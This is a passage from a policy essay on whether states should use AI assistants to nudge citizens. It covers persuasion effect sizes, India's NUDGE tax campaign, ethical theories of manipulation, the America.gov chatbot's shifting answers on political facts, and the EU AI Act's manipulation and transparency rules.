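If an agency sends a letter to a million people and gets the nudge units' average gain of 1.4 percentage points, 14,000 more people will act. Suppose it instead invites them to talk with an AI, and the conversations raise the rate of action by 19.7 points, the effect on signatures in the 2026 petition experiment. To match the letter, about 71,000 people, or just over 7% of those invited, would have to take part. If 1% took part, 1,970 more people would act, and if half did, 98,500 more would.

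The two figures measure different things. The 1.4-point effect is averaged over everyone who was sent the letter, including people who ignored it, so if half the recipients read it, the effect among readers would be 2.8 points. The 19.7-point effect is only for paid participants signing a petition, which is easier than claiming a benefit. People who accept an invitation to chat are also unlikely to be typical, and if most of them were going to act anyway, the conversation would add little.

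The effect of an AI conversation may also fade before people can act on it. The petition experiment counted signatures immediately after the conversation, but a pensioner may not be able to claim until the following week. There is no good estimate of how quickly the effect on later actions fades, so the best guide is how quickly the effect on opinions fades. In Chen, Kalla and colleagues' *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot's effect on support for a policy fell from about 13 percentage points to 5 in five weeks. In the follow-up to the contest between AI and expert persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points on the opinion scale to 1.9 over five to ten months. The table below applies these rates of decline to the 19.7 points.

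| When the person can act | Effect remaining | Share who must chat to match a letter at 1.4 pp | Share who must chat to match a letter at 0.5 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the conversation | 19.7 pp | 7% | 2.5% |
| Five weeks later | 7.6 pp | 18% | 7% |
| Five to ten months later | 2.9 pp | 48% | 17% |

The last column uses the median government nudge instead of the average. The lower rows are rough estimates because effects on opinions and actions may fade at different rates, but they suggest that an assistant that can complete a claim on the spot has a large advantage over one that can only recommend making it.

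The vaccine trials are easier to compare with letters, because their results include people who ignored the chatbot. Hou's 5.3 points, for example, include the 19% of parents with no confirmed use. But everyone in these trials had agreed to join a study. Ordinary text messages have worked on a far larger scale. In *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies*, Milkman and colleagues assigned 689,693 Walmart pharmacy patients to one of 22 text reminders or to no message. The reminders raised flu vaccination at pharmacies by an average of 2.0 points over three months. The most effective ones told patients that a flu shot was waiting for them and were sent on more than one day. To be worth using for the same purpose, a chatbot would have to outperform those texts at the same cost.

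### What it costs to start a conversation

Chen's team tried to find out how many people would talk to a persuasive chatbot and how much it would cost to recruit them. They first ran two survey experiments with about 10,400 people. Chatbots built on 2024 and 2025 versions of Claude were about as persuasive as videos of people making the same case, including real campaign advertisements. The team then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to have a conversation.

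| How the campaign reached people | Cost per conversation or view | Estimated cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey website | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than video advertisements, but this depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that conversations would work as well in real life as in their experiment, while video advertisements would have only 1% of their experimental effect. That 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed. The median estimate was 14%, which would cut the cost of persuading someone by video to about $7. They chose the low figure to be conservative about existing campaign methods, and they say they may be overstating what the chatbot would achieve.

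Their figures on reach don't rely on that assumption. The advertisement offering $1 appeared to 8,253 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, inviting a million people would produce about 8,800 conversations and, with the full 19.7-point effect, about 1,700 extra actions. Sending a million people a letter with the average effect would produce 14,000.

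Each of those extra actions would cost only about $19. The main obstacle is that an agency would run out of people willing to talk. Today's models are considerably stronger than the ones Chen's team used, and better models would make each conversation more effective, but they wouldn't by themselves get anyone to click on an advertisement. A government letter might do better than a university's advertisement because people have more reason to open it.

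### How a state could reach more people

Governments can start conversations in ways that a political campaign can't. The most powerful is to make an assistant the only way to get a service. If a million people had to use it to renew a licence or claim a benefit, nearly all of them would engage. An effect of 1.4 percentage points would then match the letter without printing or postage, and an effect of 19.7 points would produce 197,000 extra actions.

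No trial has measured how much an assistant can influence people who have to use it to get a service. They might be more receptive than paid volunteers because the subject matters to them, or less receptive because they want to finish and leave. Some would give up, as one in eight parents did in Sehgal's study. They could then go without the service, and an agency that counted only the people who finished would miss them.

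Repeated contact is a milder option, and three of the four trials in the table above used it. In Beijing, the advantage of the AI advice over the text report grew between the first and second weeks and then stayed roughly level, so later messages may have sustained the savings but did not increase them. The system also updated a summary of each student every week, as an assistant with a memory could. It is unclear whether this helped, because the same students also got more detailed and practical messages than everyone else. The personalised messages held attention somewhat better, with about 70% of recipients opening at least one report and sending at least one reply, compared with 57% of those who got the text report.

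Software can also keep adjusting its messages while a campaign runs. Jeunen and Wheeler (2025), in *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging*, tested this on 6.4 million users of a private app for filing income tax. Half got messages under the app's existing rules. For the other half, software decided when to write, whether to use email or another channel, and which version of the message to send.

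The software used Thompson sampling, which estimates how well each option works and how uncertain that estimate is. It then draws a random value from each option's plausible range, uses the option with the highest draw, and updates its estimates after seeing what the person does. Over time, it chooses successful options more often but still occasionally tries uncertain ones.

Messages chosen this way led to 21% fewer unsubscribes than those sent under the old rules, and more people filed early. But the two groups had converged by the tax deadline, so there was no sign that the software got more people to file. A count taken two weeks before the deadline would have made the software look much better than one taken on the day. Fewer unsubscribes would still be valuable to an agency, because reminders can drive people to unsubscribe and miss every later message. Both authors work for Aampe,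 which makes the software.

### What governments have tried so far

As far as published records show, no government has yet run a randomised trial comparing nudges from an AI assistant with ordinary government messages. Hou's trial comes closest because local education bureaus, schools and disease-control centres helped plan it, but academic researchers ran it.

Governments are still testing conventional messages on a large scale. *Interventions to Bolster Benefits Take-Up* (2025) covers trials in California of emails, automated calls and texts, which helped thousands of low-income people claim tax credits and stimulus payments. In Indonesia, *Building Tax Compliance from the Start* is a registered plan to compare formal and casual messages among about 1.1 million new taxpayers between September 2026 and May 2027.

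The best-known recent campaign is India's NUDGE ("Non-intrusive Usage of Data to Guide and Enable"), though its methods suggest less behavioural science than its name does. Foreign governments tell India's tax authority about accounts that Indian residents hold abroad, and officials look for people who left those accounts off their tax returns. According to the Central Board of Direct Taxes' *CBDT launches 2nd NUDGE initiative to strengthen voluntary compliance* (2025), these people get texts and emails advising them to correct their returns by a set date "to avoid penal consequences". The Income Tax Department's *Initiative to encourage taxpayers to voluntarily review deduction exemption claims* (2025) describes similar messages to people who appear to have claimed false deductions, such as for bogus donations to political parties.

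Officials say they select NUDGE's recipients with "advanced data analytics", which could mean machine learning or a simple comparison of two lists. The messages are texts and emails, and officials have not described any AI that writes them or talks to taxpayers. NUDGE therefore provides evidence about targeting with data, but hardly any about AI-delivered nudges. It also works partly as a threat rather than purely as a nudge, because a message revealing that the tax authority knows about a foreign account makes punishment seem much more likely.

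After the first campaign, which began in November 2024, 24,678 taxpayers reportedly revised their returns and disclosed foreign assets worth about 292 billion rupees. In an answer to parliament reproduced by TaxGuru (2026), the finance ministry credited the wider programme with 11.1 million revised or updated returns over two years and about 88 billion rupees in revenue. But these are totals with no control group, so we can't tell how many people would have corrected their returns anyway. The tax board says the 24,678 included several people it had not directly contacted.

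The ministry was responding to a complaint from a member of parliament, who asked about "obtuse messages" that gave people three or four days to revise their returns, and about refunds held up for honest taxpayers, especially older ones. Messages based on risk scores will reach some people who have done nothing wrong, and a count of revised returns doesn't include the worry the messages cause them or any mistaken corrections they make.

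The tax board's chief, Ravi Agrawal, has said that other agencies could copy the campaign, according to the Free Press Journal's *Tax Dept's NUDGE Campaign Can Be Model For Better Governance Across Agencies*. The board is also considering messages about smaller foreign accounts and alerts on its online tax portal, according to Taxonation's *CBDT mulls inclusion of lower value account, pre-filling alerts on e-portal*. Portal alerts would reach people while they were dealing with their tax, as a state assistant would. The board could measure the alerts' effect by first showing them to a random half of users.

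## Is it legitimate for a state to steer people who came for help?

People who use a state assistant have asked for help, unlike people who get a reminder letter from the tax office. Most of those asking probably expect an answer that serves their interests, which makes some steering easy to justify. A pensioner who asks how to pay a heating bill will hardly object if the reply starts with the benefit most likely to cover it. Steering people toward the government's own goals is harder to justify than it would be in a letter, because the government would be using their request for help to do it.

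### The case for permission

Thaler and Sunstein call their position libertarian paternalism. It is paternalistic because the government tries to improve people's choices, and libertarian because people remain free to choose something else. Improvement is supposed to be judged by the person's own standards. A nudge towards Pension Credit meets this test if the pensioner, knowing the facts and having had time to think, would be glad to have claimed. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (2008) observed that the idea already appealed to both the political right and the left, and that Thaler and Sunstein had advised Barack Obama and been warmly received by David Cameron's Conservatives.

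The best practical argument for nudging is that a policy of never steering anyone harms some people, and they tend to be the ones who most need help. A pensioner who never claims a benefit worth £40 a week loses £2,080 a year. A parent who keeps putting off the HPV vaccine may leave a child exposed to a cancer that the vaccine would have prevented. An assistant that mentions a benefit only when somebody asks for it by name mainly helps people who already know the system or have a relative who does.

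Sunstein goes further in *The Ethics of Nudging*, arguing that concern for people's welfare often requires governments to nudge. He argues that concern for autonomy often requires it too, partly because nudges let people save their limited time and attention for what matters most to them. This argument fits our pensioner well, since someone in a cold house has more important things to think about than the order in which to read eligibility rules.

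Sunstein's 2024 article *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* applies the idea to AI systems that learn what a person cares about and recommend options accordingly, correcting for missing information and for common mistakes such as ignoring future costs. A government version might ask a jobseeker about pay, hours and travel, then rank training courses by the answers. Jobseekers who want different things would get different rankings, which would not be possible with a letter. Sunstein also warns that the people who build such systems may have their own interests, and the e-book experiment showed how strongly a chatbot can steer people towards what its operator wants to promote.

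### Does the lack of a neutral presentation justify steering?

The government can't avoid influencing people, as the engineering of GOV.UK Chat shows. Defenders of nudging often conclude that it may as well influence them for the better, but that doesn't follow. Any wording an agency chooses will affect the number of claims, but the agency can choose it because it is accurate and answers the question, rather than because it produces the most claims.

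Influence that an agency tunes for a result can be much larger than unplanned influence. Suppose an assistant's designers make ten small decisions about order and wording, each of which raises or lowers claims by half a percentage point, and the effects add up. If the designers ignore claims, the effects will have no consistent direction and will largely cancel out, and about two times in three the total will be a point or less either way. If they always pick the version that raises claims, the total will be five points, and it will keep growing for as long as the agency keeps tuning.

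The neutrality argument also covers only part of what an assistant can do. An assistant has to use some order and some wording. But an agency can choose whether its assistant answers a pensioner's third objection, remembers what the pensioner said last month or asks how a call went the day after, so those features need a separate justification.

Still, once an agency knows that its assistant lists Pension Credit below fuel discounts, and that pensioners lose money as a result, leaving the order alone is a decision too. The agency then has a duty to consider the effects of its wording, but that duty does not entitle it to maximise them.

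### Autonomy, dignity and the hypernudge

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch published an early and influential objection to nudging in 2010. They distinguish freedom, in the narrow sense of having options, from control over one's own deliberation. They argue that a nudge leaves the options in place but "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing" (quoted in Gingerich 2015, *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*). *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins 2018) quotes their complaint about policies that "take advantage of people's psychological foibles", even for people's own good.

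By this standard, an assistant that explains how savings affect a claim does nothing wrong, but one that leaves a box ticked because few people untick boxes needs a justification. Hausman and Welch treat the threat to a person's control as a reason against a nudge that other reasons can outweigh. Hausman (2018) accepts that people often make bad judgements and tries to define when paternalistic policy is attractive.

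The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron framed the objection in terms of dignity in a 2014 New York Review of Books essay on Sunstein's work. He wrote that nudging uses people's inertia rather than teaching them to think about retirement. He complained that "my choosing is being made a mere means to my ends by somebody else", in a passage that The Living Library reproduces.

The philosopher Joseph Heath replied to Waldron in *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism*, a post on the blog In Due Course. He calls Waldron's view a precise statement of what he thinks people should stop believing. In his book *Enlightenment 2.0*, Heath argues that people reason well largely because their surroundings help them to, so improving those surroundings doesn't insult anyone's reason. Heath's argument is more convincing for benefits, because nobody's dignity depends on mastering the rules of Pension Credit,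 and most people would happily leave them to somebody else. Waldron's complaint is stronger when the choice turns on the person's own values, such as whether to accept a treatment with serious side effects.

Waldron's second worry is harder to answer. He finds "very little awareness in these books about the problem of trust" (quoted in the blog Further or Alternatively, 2014). Companies certainly manipulate the choices they offer, but he doubts that regulators deserve more confidence. Officials misjudge things like everybody else, and they have budgets to protect and ministers to please. Experience in a nudge unit also doesn't seem to help people predict which nudges will work.

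The legal scholar Karen Yeung argued in 2017 that data-driven systems make all of this worse. She coined the term "hypernudge" for steering that continually changes what each person sees in response to what that person does. Such a system also sends data back to its operator, who can store them and reuse them for other purposes, and it adjusts the choices everyone is offered in response to trends across the population. Yeung was writing mainly about companies such as Google and Facebook, but a state assistant with a memory and a target could work in the same way. The tax-filing app that learned when and how to message its users already has most of the capabilities needed.

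Yeung describes hypernudges as extremely powerful, but tailored and adaptive messages have had modest or mixed effects in trials. Her argument about control is stronger. Two neighbours who get the same letter can compare it, complain together or take it to a journalist. If each has a different conversation with an assistant, neither can tell whether it pressed one of them harder, and critics have no shared message to show the public.

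### Can publicity keep nudging under control?

Thaler and Sunstein's own safeguard is the publicity principle, which they take from the political philosopher John Rawls. It bars a government from using any influence that it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens. An agency could easily defend an assistant that mentions Pension Credit to anyone who describes a low income, but it would struggle to defend one that presses harder when the user sounds lonely.

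The principle has two weaknesses. It depends on what officials would be willing to defend, so it restrains a shameless government less than a cautious one. It also lets officials defend a policy in general while nobody notices a particular use of it. Bovens saw this problem early and distinguished telling the public that the government uses a type of nudge from making each use detectable. He thought an attentive person should be able to spot each use. Large type on a letter passes this stricter test because anyone can see it. The order of facts in a chat reply mostly fails because the user never sees the other orders.

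In *The Power to Nudge*, the philosopher Andreas Schmidt responds to the objection that nudges give governments power over citizens that nobody controls. He argues that governments can avoid this by making nudges transparent and putting them under democratic control, and that public nudges can counter the influence companies already have over people's choices. This is a good answer for letters, which a parliamentary committee could read in an afternoon. Officials don't write an assistant's replies themselves, so the committee would need the system prompt, the target engineers tuned the system to meet, and a fair sample of conversations. A government can meet Schmidt's conditions, but not if it keeps these three things secret.

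### When does influence become manipulation?

Suppose the pensioner gets one of three replies about the heating bill. Each says, truthfully, that the pensioner probably qualifies for Pension Credit, that it would pay about £40 a week, and that a claim requires bank statements. They differ only in the last two sentences:

- **Reasons:** "That would cover most of this bill. Would you like to know how to claim?"
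- **Social cue:** "Most people who qualify already claim. I've opened the form for you."
- **Guilt:** "You said your daughter worries about you. Imagine how she would feel if she found you sitting in the cold."

Sunstein considers influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The philosopher Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards the manipulator thinks they should meet, for instance by provoking more guilt than the situation deserves. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation in 2019 as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides.

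| Closing sentences | Sunstein | Noggle | Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | Not manipulative |
| Social cue | Borderline | Depends on whether the designers think popularity is a good reason to claim | Manipulative if it works on a habit of conformity that the user doesn't notice |
| Guilt | Manipulative | Manipulative if the guilt is out of proportion | Perhaps not, since the pressure is plain to see |

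The first reply isn't manipulative under any of the three accounts, but the accounts differ on the other two. The guilt reply is the one most readers would call manipulative, yet it is the hardest case for the hidden-influence account, because people can feel a guilt trip while it is happening. Sunstein's test easily counts it as manipulative, but the word "sufficiently" leaves a lot to judgement, which makes the test awkward to write into a rule.

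Noggle's test is harder to apply to an assistant than to a letter because it depends on what the manipulator was trying to do. Perhaps nobody at the agency was trying to make the pensioner feel guilty. An official wrote "encourage eligible people to claim", and the model produced the line about the daughter. This still seems to be manipulation, and it is sensible to hold the agency responsible for the result it tuned the assistant to produce and for the tactics it failed to rule out.

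Even the first reply can be criticized. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) argues that nudges can be compatible with reasoning well, but raises the separate worry that designers can rely on people's reasoning to lead them to the designers' ends. An agency might test twenty wordings, keep the one that produces the most claims, and still give only true and relevant reasons. The pensioner would be thinking clearly, but about considerations the agency had picked for their effect. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on what the agency was trying to achieve.

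### What is special about an assistant

People consult an assistant as they would an adviser, so its purpose matters more than a leaflet's. Someone who asks a financial adviser about pensions expects a recommendation that suits them, and would feel cheated to learn that the adviser earned a commission on it, even if the product was decent. A state assistant can have a similar conflict of interest when the agency that runs it has a target for revenue collected or people moved off benefits. Users are unlikely to notice this, just as few readers in the e-book experiment noticed the chatbot's bias.

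An adviser also hears things that a letter-writer never would. The pensioner mentioned living alone to get a better answer, and using that fact to find the right benefit respects the reason for sharing it, but using it to choose the most effective pressure does not. Official records raise the same problem on a larger scale. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that people will sign in to the American site through an existing government login, and that the president's order says it must not create "a centralized Federal system of records". That rule limits what the government can collect in one place, but it doesn't settle how an assistant may use what a person types.

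The assistant may also become the only practical way to get a service. Washenko (2026), in *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*, reports that the administration wants America.gov to be the main portal for federal services. Stan reports that the order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, with exceptions that include tax filing. People who disliked the assistant could avoid it if offices and phone lines stayed open. If those closed, the steering might no longer count as nudging, because someone who needed a passport, for example, couldn't avoid the assistant as easily as they could throw away a letter.

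Finally, an assistant's words carry official authority, so people may mistake a suggestion for a rule. Gordon (2026), in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, recounts that New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in 2023, reportedly told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers and told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, both of which are illegal there. The city has since taken the chatbot down. These were errors, not nudges, but landlords had more reason than usual to believe the advice because it came from the city.

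Authority of this kind is easy to lose. Gordon cites a poll by the Partnership for Public Service in which only 27% of Americans said they trusted the federal government, down from 33% in 2025. He argues that people trust public information when they understand the intentions of the institution behind it. An agency that steers people without telling them why puts that understanding at risk and may lose users who came for something else.

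### Whose goal does the nudge serve?

The easiest nudges to justify serve a goal that the user has stated. If a pensioner wants to pay a heating bill, the assistant can nudge them to claim Pension Credit, which would help. A jobseeker who says "I keep putting off my applications" has practically asked for a reminder. In these cases the agency isn't substituting its own aim for the person's, but it still has to be honest, and it should stop when the person says no.

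Goals that officials infer are a weaker basis for nudging. Officials can reasonably assume that someone with an unpaid bill would like more money, but they have less reason to assume that a hesitant parent "really" wants a vaccination. *A Political Justification of Nudging* argues that governments often can't identify people's true preferences, and that nudges may be easier to defend as a way of preventing costs to others. Someone who saves too little for old age, for example, may leave taxpayers to make up the difference. An agency that nudges for this reason should say so, and not claim that the nudge is for the person's own benefit.

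Tax is the clearest case of a public goal. Legislators have decided what people owe, everybody else bears the cost when someone doesn't pay, and an assistant that reminds users of a deadline does nothing underhand. But the interests of the user and the agency can diverge. Suppose a self-employed plumber asks about a tax bill too large to pay at once. The agency would like the whole sum now, while the plumber may need to pay in instalments. If the assistant puts "pay in full today" first and mentions instalments only on request, it is advising on the agency's behalf. The government may collect the tax, but it shouldn't do so by hiding a lawful option from a taxpayer who asked for help.

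With other public goals, people have a legal right to refuse. Organ donation saves lives, and the British government openly asks people to register as donors. An assistant could make the same request at the end of a driving-licence renewal, as the GOV.UK page did. Arguing with people who declined would be different, because the law leaves that decision to them. Employment services fall in between, since a jobseeker and a department may both want the jobseeker to find work but disagree about whether to take the first job available.

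Nudges towards contested or political goals are the hardest to defend. An assistant that nudged users towards a more favourable view of the government's record on prices would be using public money and official authority to shape the opinions voters use to hold the government to account. Voters who dislike a government's tax policy can vote it out, but that remedy works less well if the government has been influencing how they judge it. Some nudges are hard to classify as political or not. America.gov's mention of Trump Accounts helped a parent who had asked about investing, but it also advertised a scheme named after the president.

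### America.gov on 29 and 30 September 2026

America.gov was an early test of how far a government controls what its assistant tells people about politics. On the morning of its launch, 29 September, the site contradicted the president on several subjects. *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* (Katz, 2026) reports that the site named Joe Biden as the winner in 2020 and cited the National Archives' record of 306 electoral votes to 232. Asked about fraud, it replied that official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome. It also attributed recent global warming largely to human emissions.

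The refusals began while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, according to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. The site said it couldn't answer "political questions" when asked again about the 2020 election, and when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, found that in the morning the site used official data to show that grocery prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025. It refused the question by the afternoon, but was answering such questions again by the evening.

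On Wednesday the results varied between users. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) describes asking that question at about 9:15 a.m. and getting the reply that the site did "not provide political commentary, including election results". An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, while a colleague in Arkansas got the correct answer. Rephrasing the question sometimes changed the response. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the site also refused to answer on election fraud that day, but still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever. By late afternoon, Lotz was again getting answers like those from just after the launch.

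Nobody outside the government has established the cause. The White House said only that it would continue to update the site to provide accurate and reliable information, and the General Services Administration did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about its guardrails. Fortune blamed the White House in its headline on the Associated Press story, Weissert's *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (2026), and Legum called the change censorship. Neither text shows who changed what.

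Innocent explanations are possible. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel agency, told Lotz that a question about an election may be so close to the limit of what a model treats as too political that whether it answers is a matter of chance. The site runs on two models, which may handle the same question differently. It also stores some answers for up to two hours and reuses them, so one person might see an old reply while another sees a new one. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible, but said the guardrails might also be pushing answers towards what the president or his party wants.

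Chance and stored answers explain the mixture on Wednesday quite well. They explain the first refusals less well, because several topics that embarrassed the president became off limits within hours of the launch. Somebody may have tightened a defensible rule against political commentary and blocked plain facts by accident. The reports are also consistent with deliberate suppression, though it would have been a clumsy attempt, because the inflation answer survived and the election answers came back.

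The episode shows that an official assistant's answers on a matter of public record can change within hours, without notice, and that citizens can't find out why. Lotz describes such answers as "shaped by models, instructions and guardrails the public can't see". The episode doesn't show that the White House ordered the refusals, or that America.gov has steered anyone's choice about a benefit or a treatment. The first day's answers even count in the site's favour, since a government that controlled every reply would probably not have launched an assistant that contradicted the president.

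Journalists caught this change because they were all asking the same famous question and knew the right answer. If a new instruction had made the site slightly less likely to mention a benefit the government wanted to cut, each user would have seen one plausible reply and had no familiar fact to check it against. Relying on outsiders to notice covert steering will therefore work best for the questions where such steering is least likely to succeed.

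### Boosts as an alternative

Waldron ended his essay, as The New Republic quotes it, by wishing he could be "made a better chooser". The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff developed an approach along these lines in *Nudging and Boosting* (2017). A boost builds a person's ability to decide, and its effect should last after the intervention ends. People have to cooperate for a boost to work, so governments can't easily use one in secret. One of their examples is teaching people to restate a medical risk as a count, such as 3 in every 1,000 patients, which makes test results easier to interpret. Another is a training course in the Dominican Republic that taught simple rules of thumb, which improved small firms' bookkeeping more than standard accounting lessons did.

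An assistant is well suited to some boosts, because it can explain a rule, check whether the person has understood and try again. It could teach our pensioner to ask, for any benefit, what counts as income, what counts as savings and whether receiving it gives access to other benefits. It could show a jobseeker how to compare two courses by the wages of past students. It could also help people question its advice by telling them to ask which options it has left out.

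But boosts take time and effort, and the people who most need help may have little of either. GOV.UK Chat's early users asked too few questions to be taught much. A skill is also less useful for a decision that people make only once, as is usually the case with a first claim for Pension Credit. The vaccine trials suggest that practical help with the next step changes behaviour more than better understanding does. A government could also use boosts as an excuse, teaching people to find their way through forms that it should have simplified.

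The two approaches also overlap somewhat, since whoever decides which skills to teach has some influence over how people use them. A promising combination is what Samuli Reijula and Hertwig call self-nudging, in which people learn how nudges work and set up their own. A jobseeker could tell the assistant to send a reminder every Monday and to stop after a month. The agency would still decide which kinds of reminder to offer, but the jobseeker would know about the nudge, would have chosen its purpose and could switch it off.

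## What does the law already forbid or require?

The European Union bans some manipulative uses of AI, including by governments. Few nudges by a state assistant would break these bans, because they apply only to manipulation that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The United States and Britain rely mostly on older rules about propaganda, personal data and official communication, which have little to do with how a message influences its reader.

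### The European Union's two bans on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans several practices, two of which concern influence. Both of these bans have applied since February 2025, and each covers a practice only if it meets all four elements of the ban.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a), manipulation | Article 5(1)(b), exploiting vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
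| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorting it, or aiming to, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently | Materially distorting it, or aiming to |
| Harm | Significant harm to someone, actual or reasonably likely | The same |

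The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the fullest official explanation of these terms. The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025 and adopted them that July. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Subliminal techniques, such as flashing an image too fast to notice, work below conscious awareness. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, often by exploiting cognitive biases. One of the Commission's examples is a system that uses personal data to tailor highly persuasive messages to each individual. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

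The ban can apply even if no official intended the manipulation. It covers a system that learned to manipulate during training, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also stresses. An agency that tuned its assistant to increase benefit claims could therefore be responsible for tactics it never asked for. It would have a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the system's provider had taken suitable precautions.

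Material distortion means a substantial effect on a person's decision. Regulators normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the group it reaches, but they can consider its effect on particular people when the manipulation is highly personalised. An agency could not defend itself just by showing that its assistant had little effect on the average user.

Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Harm that would be minor for most adults may be significant for children or older people.

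The second ban protects fewer people but requires less proof, since nobody has to show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation, so jobseekers may qualify. Loneliness alone does not qualify someone, because anyone can be lonely, but a lonely pensioner would qualify through age. Exploiting a person's loneliness could still break the first ban.

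The Act covers public authorities, because its definitions of those who provide and use AI systems explicitly include them. Anyone affected can complain to the national regulator. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so in some countries an agency might only have to change or withdraw its assistant.

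### What counts as lawful persuasion

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which the bans do not cover. A system that persuades lawfully may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it explains its objectives and how it works, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people reach their own decision. People know that it is trying to influence them. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense.

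In the Commission's view, a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if it is open about them and users freely consent.

The requirement of significant harm matters even more. The Commission says that a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking falls outside the ban, even if users suffer some discomfort and stress, because the long-term benefit to their health outweighs them. A government could run the same chatbot. *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), from the law firm blog Privacy World, notes that the guidelines could be read as allowing manipulation meant to benefit the user.

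### Three messages under the test

Pension Credit is British, so suppose that an EU country has a similar benefit and a state assistant that sends pensioners the following messages.

| Message | Banned technique? | Significant harm likely? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You may qualify for a pension top-up. Would you like to see how to claim?" | No | No | Allowed |
| "You must claim by Friday", when no deadline exists | Yes, deception | No, if the pensioner gains money | Not banned by Article 5 |
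| "You live alone and you fell last winter. Next time, nobody may find you", to promote a paid alarm service | Probably, and it may exploit age | Depends on the distress and the cost | Possibly banned |

Whether the ban applies depends largely on harm. The false deadline is a lie by a public body, but it leaves the pensioner better off. If the assistant told the same lie to a self-employed plumber who owed tax, and the plumber took out a ruinous loan to pay by Friday, the ban could apply.

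Other laws may still prohibit the lie. EU consumer law bans misleading commercial practices whether or not they cause significant harm, and the ban can cover accurate information presented in a misleading way. But it applies to traders, and a tax office collecting tax is not a trader. It is not always obvious which public bodies are. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that the law covered a German public health insurance fund that gave its members misleading information about switching. Depending on the country, administrative law may also give the pensioner or the plumber a remedy.

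The third message is the closest to the Commission's example of personalised manipulation, because it uses something the pensioner said in confidence to frighten them. A brief scare that led them to get a cheap, useful alarm would probably not be significant harm, but repeated messages that caused lasting anxiety, or sold them a contract they could not afford, might well be. A regulator would need the conversation records to tell these cases apart.

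### The duty to say that it is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, postponed other parts of the Act but not this duty, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are also non-binding, treat an agency that builds a chatbot and runs it under its own name as a provider. They list public-service chatbots among the systems covered. The agency must tell people in clear and accessible language, by the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI system. Calling the system an "assistant" or including a line in the terms and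 conditions is not enough.

One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as conversations with older people or conversations about health, legal or financial advice. Much of what people ask a state assistant falls into these categories. No notice is needed where it is obvious that the other party is an AI, but an agency can't rely on this exception for a service open to the general public, because some users will be children, older people or people who know little about AI.

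National regulators do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Giving the transparency notice required by Article 50 does not make an otherwise illegal system legal.

The notice has to disclose that the other party is a machine, but not what the machine is meant to achieve. Such a notice is a weak safeguard against steering, since voters who knew that a chatbot would try to persuade them still changed their opinions.

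### When helping with benefits becomes high-risk

Under the AI Act, systems classed as high-risk face heavier duties, including risk management, data quality checks, and human oversight. These systems include AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services. Whether the heavier duties apply to an assistant therefore depends largely on whether it judges eligibility or only helps people find and fill in forms.

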